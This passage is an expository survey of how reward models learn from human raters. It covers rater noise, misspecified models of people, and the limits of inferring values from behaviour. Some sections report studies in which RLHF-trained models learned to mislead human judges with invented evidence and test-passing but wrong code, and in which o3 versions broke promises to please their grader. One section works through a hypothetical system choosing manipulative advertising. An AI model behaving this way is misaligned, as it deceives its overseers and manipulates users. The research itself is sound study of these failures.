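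The detailed results support smaller effects. The more consistent half of the raters gave scores 13.19 points higher than the less consistent half, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points. The flipped verdicts come from simulated panels of five raters. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels of consistent raters changed the verdict on 17 prompts and panels of inconsistent raters changed it on 11. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of these, 28 out of 150. Removing the inconsistent raters would change only 17 verdicts, or 11.3%. PluriHarms also contains many borderline prompts by design, and a small shift in scores is enough to change the verdict on those.

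### Whether removal discards sincere minorities

A high ratio may reflect careful judgement. Li and colleagues designed PluriHarms to cover the whole range from benign to clearly harmful, so a careful rater should often give very different scores to prompts on the same theme. Suppose one rater scores five self-harm prompts 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as they become more dangerous, while another scores all five 90 because they concern self-harm. If both use the whole scale elsewhere, the first has a ratio near 1 and the second a ratio of 0. A filter that removes raters with high ratios would remove the first rater and keep the second.

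The filter would also remove a point of view, because raters with high ratios tend to be more permissive. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits hardly predicted the ratio, so the filter probably wouldn't disproportionately exclude any one social group. But it could still remove a minority opinion held by people from different groups.

Some of the permissiveness may well be sincere. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm scores, while men and more educated or liberal people gave lower ones. Random answers wouldn't produce this pattern, although traits like these explained only 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% counting combinations of traits.

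Asking the same people again would help distinguish sincerely permissive raters, who should give low scores a second time, from people answering at random, who would not do so reliably. Without a retest, treating the stricter scores as a correction means assuming that the stricter raters were right. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting raters in this way improves a reward model.

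### Agreement between raters and within one rater

Recent studies often find that raters agree on 70% to 80% of comparisons. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports, and two experts agreed 71.4% of the time on average. Random answers would agree about 50% of the time, so the experts were 43% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. They agreed more about law and science than about the arts and daily life. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement on chatbot responses. Wu's participants matched the existing labels in a widely used RLHF dataset only 56.1% of the time.

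Few studies ask the same person the same question twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons of chatbot responses after three days and preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. They could also answer "about the same", so a changed answer wasn't necessarily a reversal.

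If we assume for simplicity that all the changes were reversals, the 68% could mean that people had firm preferences in 36% of cases and chose at random in the rest, since 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. Or they could have had a preference every time and reported it correctly 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Asking a third time wouldn't distinguish these explanations, because both predict three identical answers in 52% of cases. Asking ten times would, because the first predicts ten identical answers in 36% of cases and the second in only 11%.

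Raters can agree because they share a bias, or even when they have no preferences at all. Suppose nobody cares which of two greetings a chatbot uses, but everyone picks the longer one 90% of the time out of habit. Any two raters then agree 82% of the time, and each rater repeats their own answer just as often. Averages can be even more stable. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot responses, repeatedly split its ratings into random halves and found a reliability of about 0.97 out of 1. A similar group of raters would therefore probably produce the same averages, including the effects of any habit they share. In *TaP*, language models acting as raters agreed with one another over 90% of the time, more often than people did, which could reflect similar training as easily as better judgement.

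A reward model's accuracy can also be misleading. When Wu randomly swapped 10% of the labels in a training set, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Swapping half of the labels removed all information about preferences, but the model still gave responses different scores. The correlation between a response's score and its length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39.

### When a 75% preference is worth learning

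Random-utility theory suggests a reply to this line of criticism. Someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, which a Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 represents as a reward gap of 1.1. The changing answers then indicate how strong the preference is. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to treat constructed preferences.

The best evidence for the reply comes from Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. They asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six cases in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger study, with 52 participants, people made their usual choice at least 99% of the time in the three clear cases and 86% to 88% of the time in the three controversial ones. In the controversial cases, people changed their answers more when the weights inferred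 from their choices gave the two patients similar priority. They also took longer when they departed from their usual choice. This looks more like difficulty with close calls than carelessness or a lack of any preference, although the researchers inferred the weights partly from the repeated answers.

The reply works when a person's answers vary because of considerations the system should take into account, and when these considerations arise about as often during rating as in use. Suppose a rater prefers practical advice on three days out of four and encouraging advice on the fourth. A 75% win rate for the practical response is then a fair summary, at least if the system can't tell which kind of day it is.

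Irrelevant influences are harmless if they cancel out. For example, a habit of favouring the first response cancels out when the order is random. But if a rater with no preference picks the longer response three times out of four, response A wins 75% of the time when it is longer, and the learner would treat this habit as a weak preference for A.

Averaging a rater's choices can also hide differences between settings. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, point out that the same person finds different things appropriate in a comedy-writing assistant and a teaching assistant. Someone who always prefers joke A for a comedy script but has no preference between the jokes for a classroom might pick A 75% of the time overall. That figure is wrong for both settings, and the remedy is to tell the learner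 which setting the rater had in mind.

### Raters whose judgement shifts together

Working conditions could also change what raters prefer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that low pay, heavy workloads and repeated exposure to disturbing material might shift the judgements of many raters in the same direction. They predict that raters under strain would favour responses that offer immediate comfort over those that move on to practical help.

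If a fraction f of the answers come from raters under strain, and strain raises the probability of choosing the comforting response by δ, the overall probability rises by fδ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a comforting response that would have won 50% of comparisons wins 53%, and the reward model adds 0.12 to its reward. This shift is systematic, so it doesn't average out even if the raters are independent.

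Shared conditions can also make the average less precise. Raters who work for the same company, on the same shifts and under the same deadlines may get tired or stressed at the same time, so each extra answer adds less new information. For N raters in groups of n, with a correlation of ρ between the answers within a group, the effective number of independent raters is

N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and ρ = 0.1, the effective sample size is 1,000 / 20.9, or about 48. The standard error of a vote near 50% is then about 7 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for 1,000 independent raters.

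The arithmetic is sound, but the effect is only a hypothesis. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators and people who label unsafe material. Some of them may compare chatbot responses too, but public sources don't show how many. Nobody has measured ρ for RLHF raters, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose 0.1 as an illustration. They propose checking whether raters' preferences drift during a session, or whether many raters change at the same time, after allowing for changes in topic, instructions and the model being rated. A lack of drift would count against the hypothesis. The check requires records of who gave each answer and when, but RLHF datasets often don't identify the rater.

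## What happens when the model of the rater is wrong

Real raters will depart from any model of them, even one that combines noise, length bias, limited attention and unsettled preferences. In practice, we need to know whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct reward. If it does, every improvement in the model is worth having, but otherwise even a very good model guarantees little. Chan and colleagues found that treating biased people as merely noisy can be worse than ignoring their behaviour, but that model is badly wrong, and a slightly wrong one is the harder case.

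### A discouraging theorem and an encouraging one

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study a learner that picks the reward under which its model makes the observed actions most probable. They measure the error in the reward as the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters, which are the numbers that define the reward. They measure the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

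D = Σ p(a) log[p(a)/q(a)],

where p(a) is the probability that the person takes action a, and q(a) is the probability the model predicts for someone with the same reward. D is zero when the two agree everywhere.

The discouraging theorem applies to continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel. For any assumed model and any set of observed actions, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close as we like to the model in every situation, but the reward inferred from their actions is badly wrong. Its squared error is more than half of the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards.

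One of their examples amounts to a dial that a person can set anywhere from 0 to 1. The person likes low settings and behaves as the model predicts, except that they greatly overrate a tiny interval next to 1. Say the interval is a billionth of the dial wide, and the person is a thousand times likelier to land in it than the model predicts. They still land there only about once in a million tries, so the model is almost perfect. But a learner whose only data point falls in that interval concludes that the person likes high settings.

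Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the proof places the person's biases at exactly the actions the learner happens to observe. We have no reason to expect raters' biases to match the data in this way.

The encouraging theorem adds a condition called strong log-concavity, and then limits the error on average over possible datasets:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence.

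The average is over the situations the person actually encounters, and c measures how sharply the probability of the data falls as we move away from the best-fitting reward.

This argument for the formula ignores sampling noise. The person's own choice rates give their choices the highest average log-probability any model can. At the true reward, the assumed model falls short of that maximum by exactly the divergence, so switching to another reward can raise the average log-probability by at most this amount. Strong log-concavity means that at a distance d from the best fit, the average log-probability is lower by at least (c/2)d². If the true reward is at distance d, then (c/2)d² can't exceed the divergence, which gives the formula.

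In the career-advice example, response A is really better by 1, but raters give B extra credit for length. If the learner assumes the Boltzmann model with β = 1 and considers only gaps between −1 and 1, c is 0.197.

| Extra credit for length | Raters choosing A | Divergence | Limit on squared error | Actual squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 69% | 0.0042 | 0.042 | 0.040 |
| 1.85 | 30% | 0.40 | 4.1 | 3.4 |

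With the small bias, the inferred gap is 0.8 instead of 1, and the theorem's limit is close to the actual error. With the large bias, the theorem still holds but does not rule out the learner ranking B first.

Researchers cannot calculate the divergence in the table from their data, because it compares raters' choices with the model's prediction at the *true* reward, which nobody knows. It can therefore be large even when the fitted model predicts those choices perfectly.

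### When log-concavity holds

Hong and colleagues illustrate the condition with a choice of ice cream. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding will never make them switch to vanilla. In general, once increasing some part of the reward has started to make an action less attractive, increasing that part further can't make the action more attractive again.

Their counterexample is a person in the middle of a small grid, for whom going up is best if a parameter θ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between. This would happen if going up led to a choice of two prizes, worth θ and 10 − θ, and another direction led to a prize worth 6. Someone who keeps going up might have a low θ or a high one. The two explanations fit almost equally well, so a slight change in the model of the person could switch the learner's estimate from one to the other.

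The condition can also hold too weakly to be useful. When one option is far better, raters nearly always choose it, so their choices barely change if the gap grows further. If the learner in the career-advice example considered gaps of up to 10, c would be 0.000045, and the limit on the squared error would be about 44,000 times the divergence.

Hong and colleagues also prove that the divergence is at most proportional to a person's error about how the world works, or to the difference between the person's discount factor and the assumed one, but the constants are very large. With the settings from their grid experiments, the formula allows a divergence of about 500 when the person's discount factor is 0.97 and the learner assumes 0.98. The evidence that such errors are mild comes from the experiments.

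In one set of experiments, simulated people crossed grids that contained lava, a goal worth 3 and a nearer stopping place worth 1, and the learner had to infer the value of the goal. Some of the people underestimated how often they would slip, and others were short-sighted. In a second set, the learner inferred the position of a landing pad from pilots' attempts to land a simulated spacecraft. The pilots either misjudged their engines or were still learning. In all of the experiments, when the learner's model of the person was only slightly wrong, the error in the inferred reward was also small.

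Ten real people also played the landing game. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the pooled recordings and treated it as the true person. They then gave the learner a model that mixed this program with a near-perfect pilot. As the imitation program's share of the mix rose, the error in the inferred position fell.

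This is encouraging but limited evidence. The mixtures approach the truth along a single path, so the experiment doesn't test models that are just as close to the truth but wrong in some other way. The learner also had to infer only one number, whereas a reward for chatbot responses can be wrong in far more ways.

### Which mismatches the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors in the model would be harmless even with unlimited data. By their weaker standard, an error is harmless if the inferred reward leads to the same best behaviour as the true one. Their stricter standard also requires the two rewards to rank every possible way of behaving in the same order.

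Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply these standards to three models of the person. The first, the optimal model, assumes that people make no mistakes. The second is the Boltzmann model. The third, maximum causal entropy, assumes that people maximise reward plus a bonus for acting randomly, which favours plans that survive a slip. Their example is someone who takes a direct train instead of a slightly faster route on which they might miss a connection.

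| Assumed model | Mismatches that preserve the best behaviour | Mismatches that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any, if the person takes the best action most often and every other action sometimes | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness only |

The Boltzmann model can tolerate almost any pattern of mistakes, as long as the best action remains the person's most common one in every situation. But this is guaranteed only if some reward can reproduce the person's behaviour exactly. In Xing's example, no reward could do so, and the resulting ranking was wrong even though the majority was correct on every pair.

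The result for β is consistent with Ghosal and colleagues' finding that overestimating β is harmful, because the two studies consider different conditions. Skalse and Abate assume unlimited data and require only that the ranking be correct, while Ghosal and colleagues' learner had only a few answers and couldn't rescale the rewards to compensate.

Requiring exactly the same ranking is strict, so *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a distance between rewards instead. The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all ways of behaving identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. A small distance guarantees that optimising one reward loses little as measured by the other.

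For the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models, the error stays below a chosen distance if and only if people, whatever their true reward, behave exactly as the model predicts for someone whose reward is within that distance of theirs. Raters who give a small bonus for length meet this condition because they act like unbiased raters with slightly different tastes, but they fail it if the bonus is large enough to change the ranking.

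If the limit on the distance is strict enough, the optimal model can't meet it even when the person is optimal, because optimal behaviour shows which action is best but not how the others compare.

### Small perturbations, wrong discounting and wrong beliefs

Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, a rater chooses A over B 50.25% of the time if A is better by 0.01, and 49.75% of the time if A is worse by 0.01. So a shift of half a percentage point in behaviour is enough to reverse the ranking. Skalse and Abate prove that the same problem affects every model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward.

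Ruling out tiny rewards doesn't help, because a large reward can have almost no effect on behaviour. If entering a room earns 100 and leaving it loses 100, the two cancel for anyone who has to do both. Only the reward left after such cancellation determines the ranking, and it may be tiny.

Cancellation also explains why a wrong discount factor can do so much damage. Suppose a person goes straight to the office instead of stopping at a café, and going straight is better by 1. The learner assumes a discount factor of 0.90. It could add −90 for arriving at the café and +100 for leaving it one step later, and the reward would fit the person's choices equally well, since −90 + 0.90 × 100 = 0. But if the person's discount factor is really 0.95, the additions are worth −90 + 95 = 5, which makes the detour look better by 4.

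Skalse and Abate prove that any difference between the true and assumed discount factors, however small, allows errors of at least 0.5 on their scale. Smaller differences require larger cancelling rewards. With factors of 0.90 and 0.901, the reward for leaving the café would have to exceed 1,000 to change the verdict.

An error about the person's beliefs, or about how the world works, has a similar effect. Suppose the learner thinks that an action leads to outcomes X and Y equally often. Rewards of 1 for each outcome then fit the person's behaviour as well as rewards of 101 for X and −99 for Y, because both pairs average 1. If X actually happens 40% of the time and Y 60%, the second pair averages −19. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, two rewards produce the same behaviour on a slippery floor, but on a dry floor one favours going right and the other going left.

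### Why the two analyses reach different conclusions

Although their theorems don't contradict each other, Hong and colleagues conclude that better models of people will lead to better rewards, while Skalse and Abate see a serious challenge to inferring preferences from behaviour at all.

Part of the difference comes from how they measure error. If the true gap between two responses is 0.01 and the learner infers −0.01, the squared error is 0.0004. On Skalse and Abate's scale, the error is 1 if these are the only options, because the learner has reversed the entire ranking. Multiplying every reward by ten can produce a very large squared error, but it changes no ranking, so the error on Skalse and Abate's scale is zero. When other choices have gaps of 5, swapping two nearly equal responses adds little error on either measure.

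Hong and colleagues also average over datasets and over the situations the person encounters, and they measure the model's error only at the true reward. Skalse and Abate ask for a guarantee that covers every possible reward, so a single counterexample defeats it. Their counterexamples for discounting need rewards that cancel. The learner in Hong and colleagues' grids could vary only the value of the goal, so it could not represent such rewards. This probably explains why short-sightedness did so little harm there.

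Finally, the encouraging theorem assumes that the data single out one reward and that strong log-concavity holds. Skalse and Abate object that most real cases violate the first assumption, and that Hong and colleagues leave the second largely unexamined. Both objections apply to RLHF, where the reward model is a large neural network and many parameter settings produce the same scores.

The discounting result matters less for ordinary comparisons of chatbot responses, because a rater judges a finished text instead of planning a series of steps. The result about beliefs matters more as systems start to act in the world and raters judge actions whose effects they can't fully predict. In both cases, restricting the rewards the learner may consider would rule out many of the counterexamples. Skalse and Abate point out that this works only if the true reward is among those that remain.

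### Being wrong about the options

A learner can have the right model of how people choose and still be wrong about which options they considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shop with two packs of peanuts. One is expensive and has flashy packaging, while the other is cheaper, looks dull and contains more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. If a robot assumes the shopper considered both packs, it infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

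If the shopper considered only the flashy pack, they were certain to choose it whatever they valued, so the purchase contains no information about their preferences. Suppose a learner assumes that the shopper considered both packs and that β = 1, and compares "flashy is better by 1" with "dull is better by 1". Each purchase then multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by e, so ten purchases turn even odds into about 22,000 to 1.

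Freedman and colleagues simulated such mistakes in four grids with lava and a goal. They gave the person one random set of possible routes and the learner another. Regret here is the reward lost compared with a learner that knew the person's real options, so negative regret means the mistake helped.

| Could the person choose the best route? | Learner's set of routes | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
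| Yes | Too small | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too large | −0.04 |
| Yes | Missing some routes and including others wrongly | −0.001 |
| No | Too large | 0.23 |
| No | Missing some routes and including others wrongly | 2.06 |

The first two figures cancel exactly. If the person would choose the same route from either set, swapping the sets turns every loss into an equal gain, so the mistake makes no difference on average when both arrangements are equally likely.

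The last row contains the worst failures. In one case, the person could choose only between two long routes through lava and took the slightly better one. The learner's model wrongly included shorter routes with less lava among the options. Under that model, the person had chosen the worst route, so the learner inferred that they liked both lava and long journeys. The average regret of 2.06 comes from 24 trials and depends heavily on a few cases like this, the worst of which had a regret of 24.7. The median was zero in every row.

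Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large assumed set, which makes the worst kind of mistake less likely. But the learner can still go wrong, as in the peanut example, where its assumed set was too large.

When a rater reads and compares two responses, it is clear which options they chose between. The learner is more likely to get this wrong with longer lists. If a contractor ranking nine responses stops reading after five and puts the rest at the bottom, the learner treats the unread responses as rejected. Written demonstrations create the same problem, because a contractor asked for an ideal answer can offer only what they know how to write, and the learner treats answers they couldn't have written as rejected too.

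### What optimisation adds

Training a system on the inferred reward makes errors that overrate responses matter more, even if they are rare. Suppose one response in 100 has a flaw that raters miss and that makes it look better than any sound response. A reward model that learns the raters' mistake is wrong about only 1% of responses. But a system that writes ten responses and keeps the one with the highest score will choose a flawed one about 10% of the time. This rises to about 63% with 100 responses and nearly 100% with 1,000.

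The average error on the original data is therefore a poor guide to the error after training. Hong and colleagues dismissed their discouraging theorem because it assumed that a person's quirks fell exactly where the data lay. Training can create a similar overlap by moving the system's responses to wherever the raters' errors are. The drift penalty OpenAI used for InstructGPT limits this movement, but it also limits real improvement.

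In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on people. They trained small, 7-billion-parameter language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and the argument for it. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own tests. The researchers knew which answers and programs were correct.

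Training raised people's approval of the output by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely made the output more correct. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers people accepted rose from 47% to 70% when the reward model was built from votes on Chatbot Arena. It rose from 41% to 65% when the reward model was built from raters' judgements of similar answers, although those raters had no time limit. For programs, the share rose by 18 points.

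The trained models invented or selectively quoted evidence for wrong answers. They also wrote programs that were harder to read and that passed the evaluators' tests despite being partly wrong. Nobody had designed the training to produce this behaviour. In the programming task, however, the reward was based on a stand-in for human judgement, under which any program that passed the two simplest tests counted as correct. Wen and colleagues chose this rule after finding that evaluators relied on about two or three simple tests per program.

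These were small models by current standards, and the judges were in a hurry. But Liang and colleagues found the same pattern in 2025 with their simulated shoppers.

### Models that learn to please their grader

A system could exploit raters' errors by repeating whatever scored well. It could also learn, more generally, to work out what the grader will reward and provide it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this second tendency reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that seeks the grader's approval behaves the same as one that does what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

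The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models had learned about their grader. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other's said the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been less reliable, because a capable model might recognise that it was being tested and respond to that instead.

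They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also rose during training, though more strongly in some than in others. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and developers. This makes it less likely that the later versions had simply become more responsive to documents of any kind.

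In a separate test, the researchers compared OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat on tests. On average, the original model's behaviour shifted 33 percentage points towards the grader's preference, while the trained version's shifted 86 points. Learning to exploit one kind of grading error seems to have made the model more sensitive to graders in general.

The study used automated graders, so it doesn't show directly that models learn to please human raters. But a reward model is also an automated grader, and it inherits errors from the raters whose judgements it was trained on. A system that has learned to anticipate its grader could exploit an error that no earlier response had revealed.

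Reward-seeking would also make such errors harder to fix. Developers usually respond to a bad behaviour by penalising it in further training. Højmark and colleagues warn that this may change only what the model expects graders to reward in that setting, and leave its tendency to follow graders intact.

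## Why choices alone cannot separate errors from values

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour doesn't contain enough information to learn a model of the rater together with the reward. We therefore can't avoid the damage from assuming a wrong model by learning the model from behaviour instead. Their proof assumes that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching more choices would teach it nothing. It only has to split the behaviour π into a planner p and a reward R such that p(R) = π.

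### Any reward fits any behaviour

For any behaviour π and any reward, some planner turns that reward into π. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces π. A person's behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward. Behaviour doesn't identify the planner either, because every planner that can produce π does so for at least one reward.

Inverse reinforcement learning also has milder ambiguities. The scale of the rewards is undetermined, but this does no harm. A perfect planner might also act identically under several rewards in one environment, but we can tell those rewards apart by observing the person in enough other environments. Further observation doesn't rule out a planner that ignores the reward, because it can do so in every environment.

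A learner that uses Bayes' rule has the same problem. To work out how probable the behaviour is under a given reward, it has to average over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) P(p).

P(p) is the probability the learner assigns to each planner before observing any behaviour, and someone has to supply it. Armstrong and Mindermann see this need as a case of David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is.

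### Three explanations that always fit

Suppose a rater always picks the long, repetitive response B over the better response A. The sensible explanation is that the rater values A more but overrates length. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three degenerate explanations, which fit any behaviour but are no use for understanding the person. They also show that any explanation that fits still fits if we reverse its signs.

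| Explanation | Reward for A | Reward for B | How the planner chooses | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 1 | 0 | Adds 1.85 for length, then takes the higher | A |
| Indifferent planner | 0 | 0 | Takes B whatever the rewards | Neither |
| Greedy planner | 0 | 1 | Takes the higher | B |
| Anti-greedy planner | 0 | −1 | Takes the lower | A |
| Sensible, signs reversed | −1 | 0 | Reverses the rewards, adds 1.85 for length, then takes the higher | B |

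All five explanations predict that the rater picks B. The anti-greedy explanation agrees with the sensible one about A only because the rater is wrong here. If the same rater correctly prefers a true answer to a false one, the anti-greedy explanation implies that the false answer is better.

The degenerate explanations extend to any number of choices. The greedy one gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and the anti-greedy one gives −1 instead of 1. A system that acted on the greedy explanation would copy the person, mistakes included. If it acted on the anti-greedy explanation, it would do anything except what the person does. With an indifferent planner and zero reward, it would have no reason to choose any action over another.

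### Why simplicity does not help

Many theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann find that this rule does not eliminate contrived planners like these. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of something, and the degenerate explanations are very simple by that measure.

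Suppose the shortest program for a person's behaviour is a million bits long. Any explanation that fits the behaviour, meaning a planner and a reward, becomes a program for it once we add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward. If that instruction takes 100 bits, no explanation can be shorter than 999,900 bits. We can also build each degenerate explanation from the behaviour program itself. For the greedy one, we add a rule that picks the action with the highest reward and a rule that gives a reward of 1 to whatever the behaviour program does. If these additions take 100 bits, the degenerate explanation is at most 1,000,100 bits long, which is within 200 bits of the shortest possible.

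Reversing the signs adds even less complexity. Define −p as the planner that reverses a reward before using it, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so adding two minus signs turns any explanation into one with the opposite values. Engineers often describe a goal as a loss to minimise instead of a reward to maximise, and the two descriptions are about equally long. We therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether a number inside the program stands for something good or bad.

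Other measures of simplicity have similar trouble. The greedy planner has to run the behaviour program once for every available action, so we could penalise running time as well as complexity. But the indifferent planner runs that program only once, and Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a way to speed up the other two. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone would not rule out the greedy planner, which is very simple. Nor would limiting the complexity of the reward alone rule out a reward of zero, which is as simple as a reward can be.

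The problem also affects plausible explanations. In an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. Someone might offer $20 for a keyboard plus a fifth of the number they have just seen, so $22 after seeing 10 and $38 after seeing 90. Perhaps the keyboard is worth $20 to them and the planner adds the rest by mistake, or perhaps they like it more after seeing a large number. The same formula appears in the planner in the first case and in the reward in the second, so neither explanation is simpler.

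### How much of this is proved

The results on simplicity depend on the programming language. A language that encoded the sensible explanation as a single 0 would make it the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which the steps that build the degenerate explanations and reverse the signs are short. Common languages seem to qualify, but what makes a language reasonable in general is an open problem. Someone would also have to work out the sensible explanation before they could design a language to favour it.

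Even in a reasonable language, the proof shows only that the degenerate explanations are close to the simplest. But under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so if the sensible explanation were just 20 bits simpler than a degenerate one, it would be about a million times as probable. To rule this out, Armstrong and Mindermann rely on a conjecture that the sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones.

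They give three arguments for the conjecture. One is that a sensible explanation has to specify how large each bias is in each situation, including why anchoring seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. But a program for the person's behaviour has to reproduce these effects too, so this shows only that the sensible explanation is long, not that it is longer than necessary. Another is that centuries of work on human rationality have produced no simple method for finding the explanation. This is weak evidence, since a short explanation can still be hard to find.

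The best argument is that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. When Slovic and Tversky studied the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choices between gambles, people differed over which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Choosing one standard of rationality adds information that isn't in the behaviour. A counterargument is that the brain might compute values and then act on them imperfectly. The shortest program for behaviour might then already contain the sensible planner and reward, and the degenerate explanations would be slightly longer. Nobody has shown that the brain works this way. Even if it does, we would still have to choose between the sensible explanation and its mirror image.

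### What a system could lose

Regret here is the reward a system loses compared with the best it could have done. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem from Tom Everitt and colleagues, who studied agents that see a corrupted version of their reward. If every reward function remains possible, then whatever the system does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret that any behaviour could have under any reward function.

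Suppose a system must choose once between responses A and B, each of which could be worth anything from −1 to 1. The largest possible regret is 2, which occurs when the system picks a response worth −1 and the other is worth 1. Tossing a coin limits the expected regret to 1, and no other strategy guarantees less. Knowing all of a person's behaviour wouldn't improve this guarantee without some assumption about the planner. The guarantee concerns the worst case, though, which may require a reward that nobody would take seriously.

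A system that can influence people may have a reason to act on an explanation of their values that it considers unlikely. Suppose it could use manipulative advertising to make a person want something very easy to supply. The person's later purchases could mean either that they now value the product or that the system has overridden their values. Suppose the system gives the first explanation a probability of only 1%. If leaving the person alone is worth 10, and manipulating them is worth 1,000 under the first explanation and 5 under the second, manipulation has an expected value of 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 5, or about 15, which is more than 10. These numbers are invented, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that this can happen whenever the new preference is easy enough to satisfy and satisfying it doesn't interfere much with the old one.

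### Better prediction does not find the errors

Paul Christiano, who later led the work on learning from video comparisons, described the same difficulty in a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. In his "easy" version, we have unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any series of observations, and we have to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He considered this problem wide open and expected ordinary progress in AI to make systems good at predicting people without solving it.

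To do better than the person it learns from, a system needs to know which parts of the person's behaviour to keep and which to discard. In most of machine learning, a more accurate model is a better one, but accuracy does not help the system make this distinction. The model of errors is therefore, in Christiano's words, "the main affair".

Christiano accepts that simple models of error work well enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave roughly rationally. Designing a city or running a company is harder, because the consequences extend far beyond any simple domain. Comparisons of chatbot responses fall between these cases. A rater checking a sum has a clear goal and makes recognisable mistakes, but one judging career advice may need a view about what makes a good life.

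### How people read one another's values

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the theorem applies to people too, even though people infer each other's wants and mistakes every day and often agree about them. If people succeed at this, they must already share normative assumptions.

*Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) gives some idea of what people assume about others. In its experiment, 73 students repeatedly chose between two ways of dividing points between themselves and another player, and also predicted other players' choices. The study used the students' choices to estimate how much weight they gave to each motive, and their predictions to estimate what they expected of a stranger.

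| Motive | Average weight in people's choices | Average weight they expected in others |
|---|---|---|
| Own points | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| The other player's points | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Dislike of being behind | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Dislike of being ahead | 0.26 | −0.04 |

The students correctly expected self-interest to dominate. They also expected people to mind being behind more than being ahead, but the choices suggested the opposite. People's expectations of others were also almost unrelated to their own motives, though a study of this size could miss a weak relationship. This is some evidence against the idea that we understand others mainly by assuming they are like us.

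People also changed their expectations as they watched. In a separate experiment, 83 participants predicted the choices of four programmed players. A model that started with graded beliefs about a player's motives and updated them by Bayes' rule fitted these predictions much better than models that never updated or that remembered only the last choice. It also outperformed over 15,000 models that sorted players into a few fixed types.

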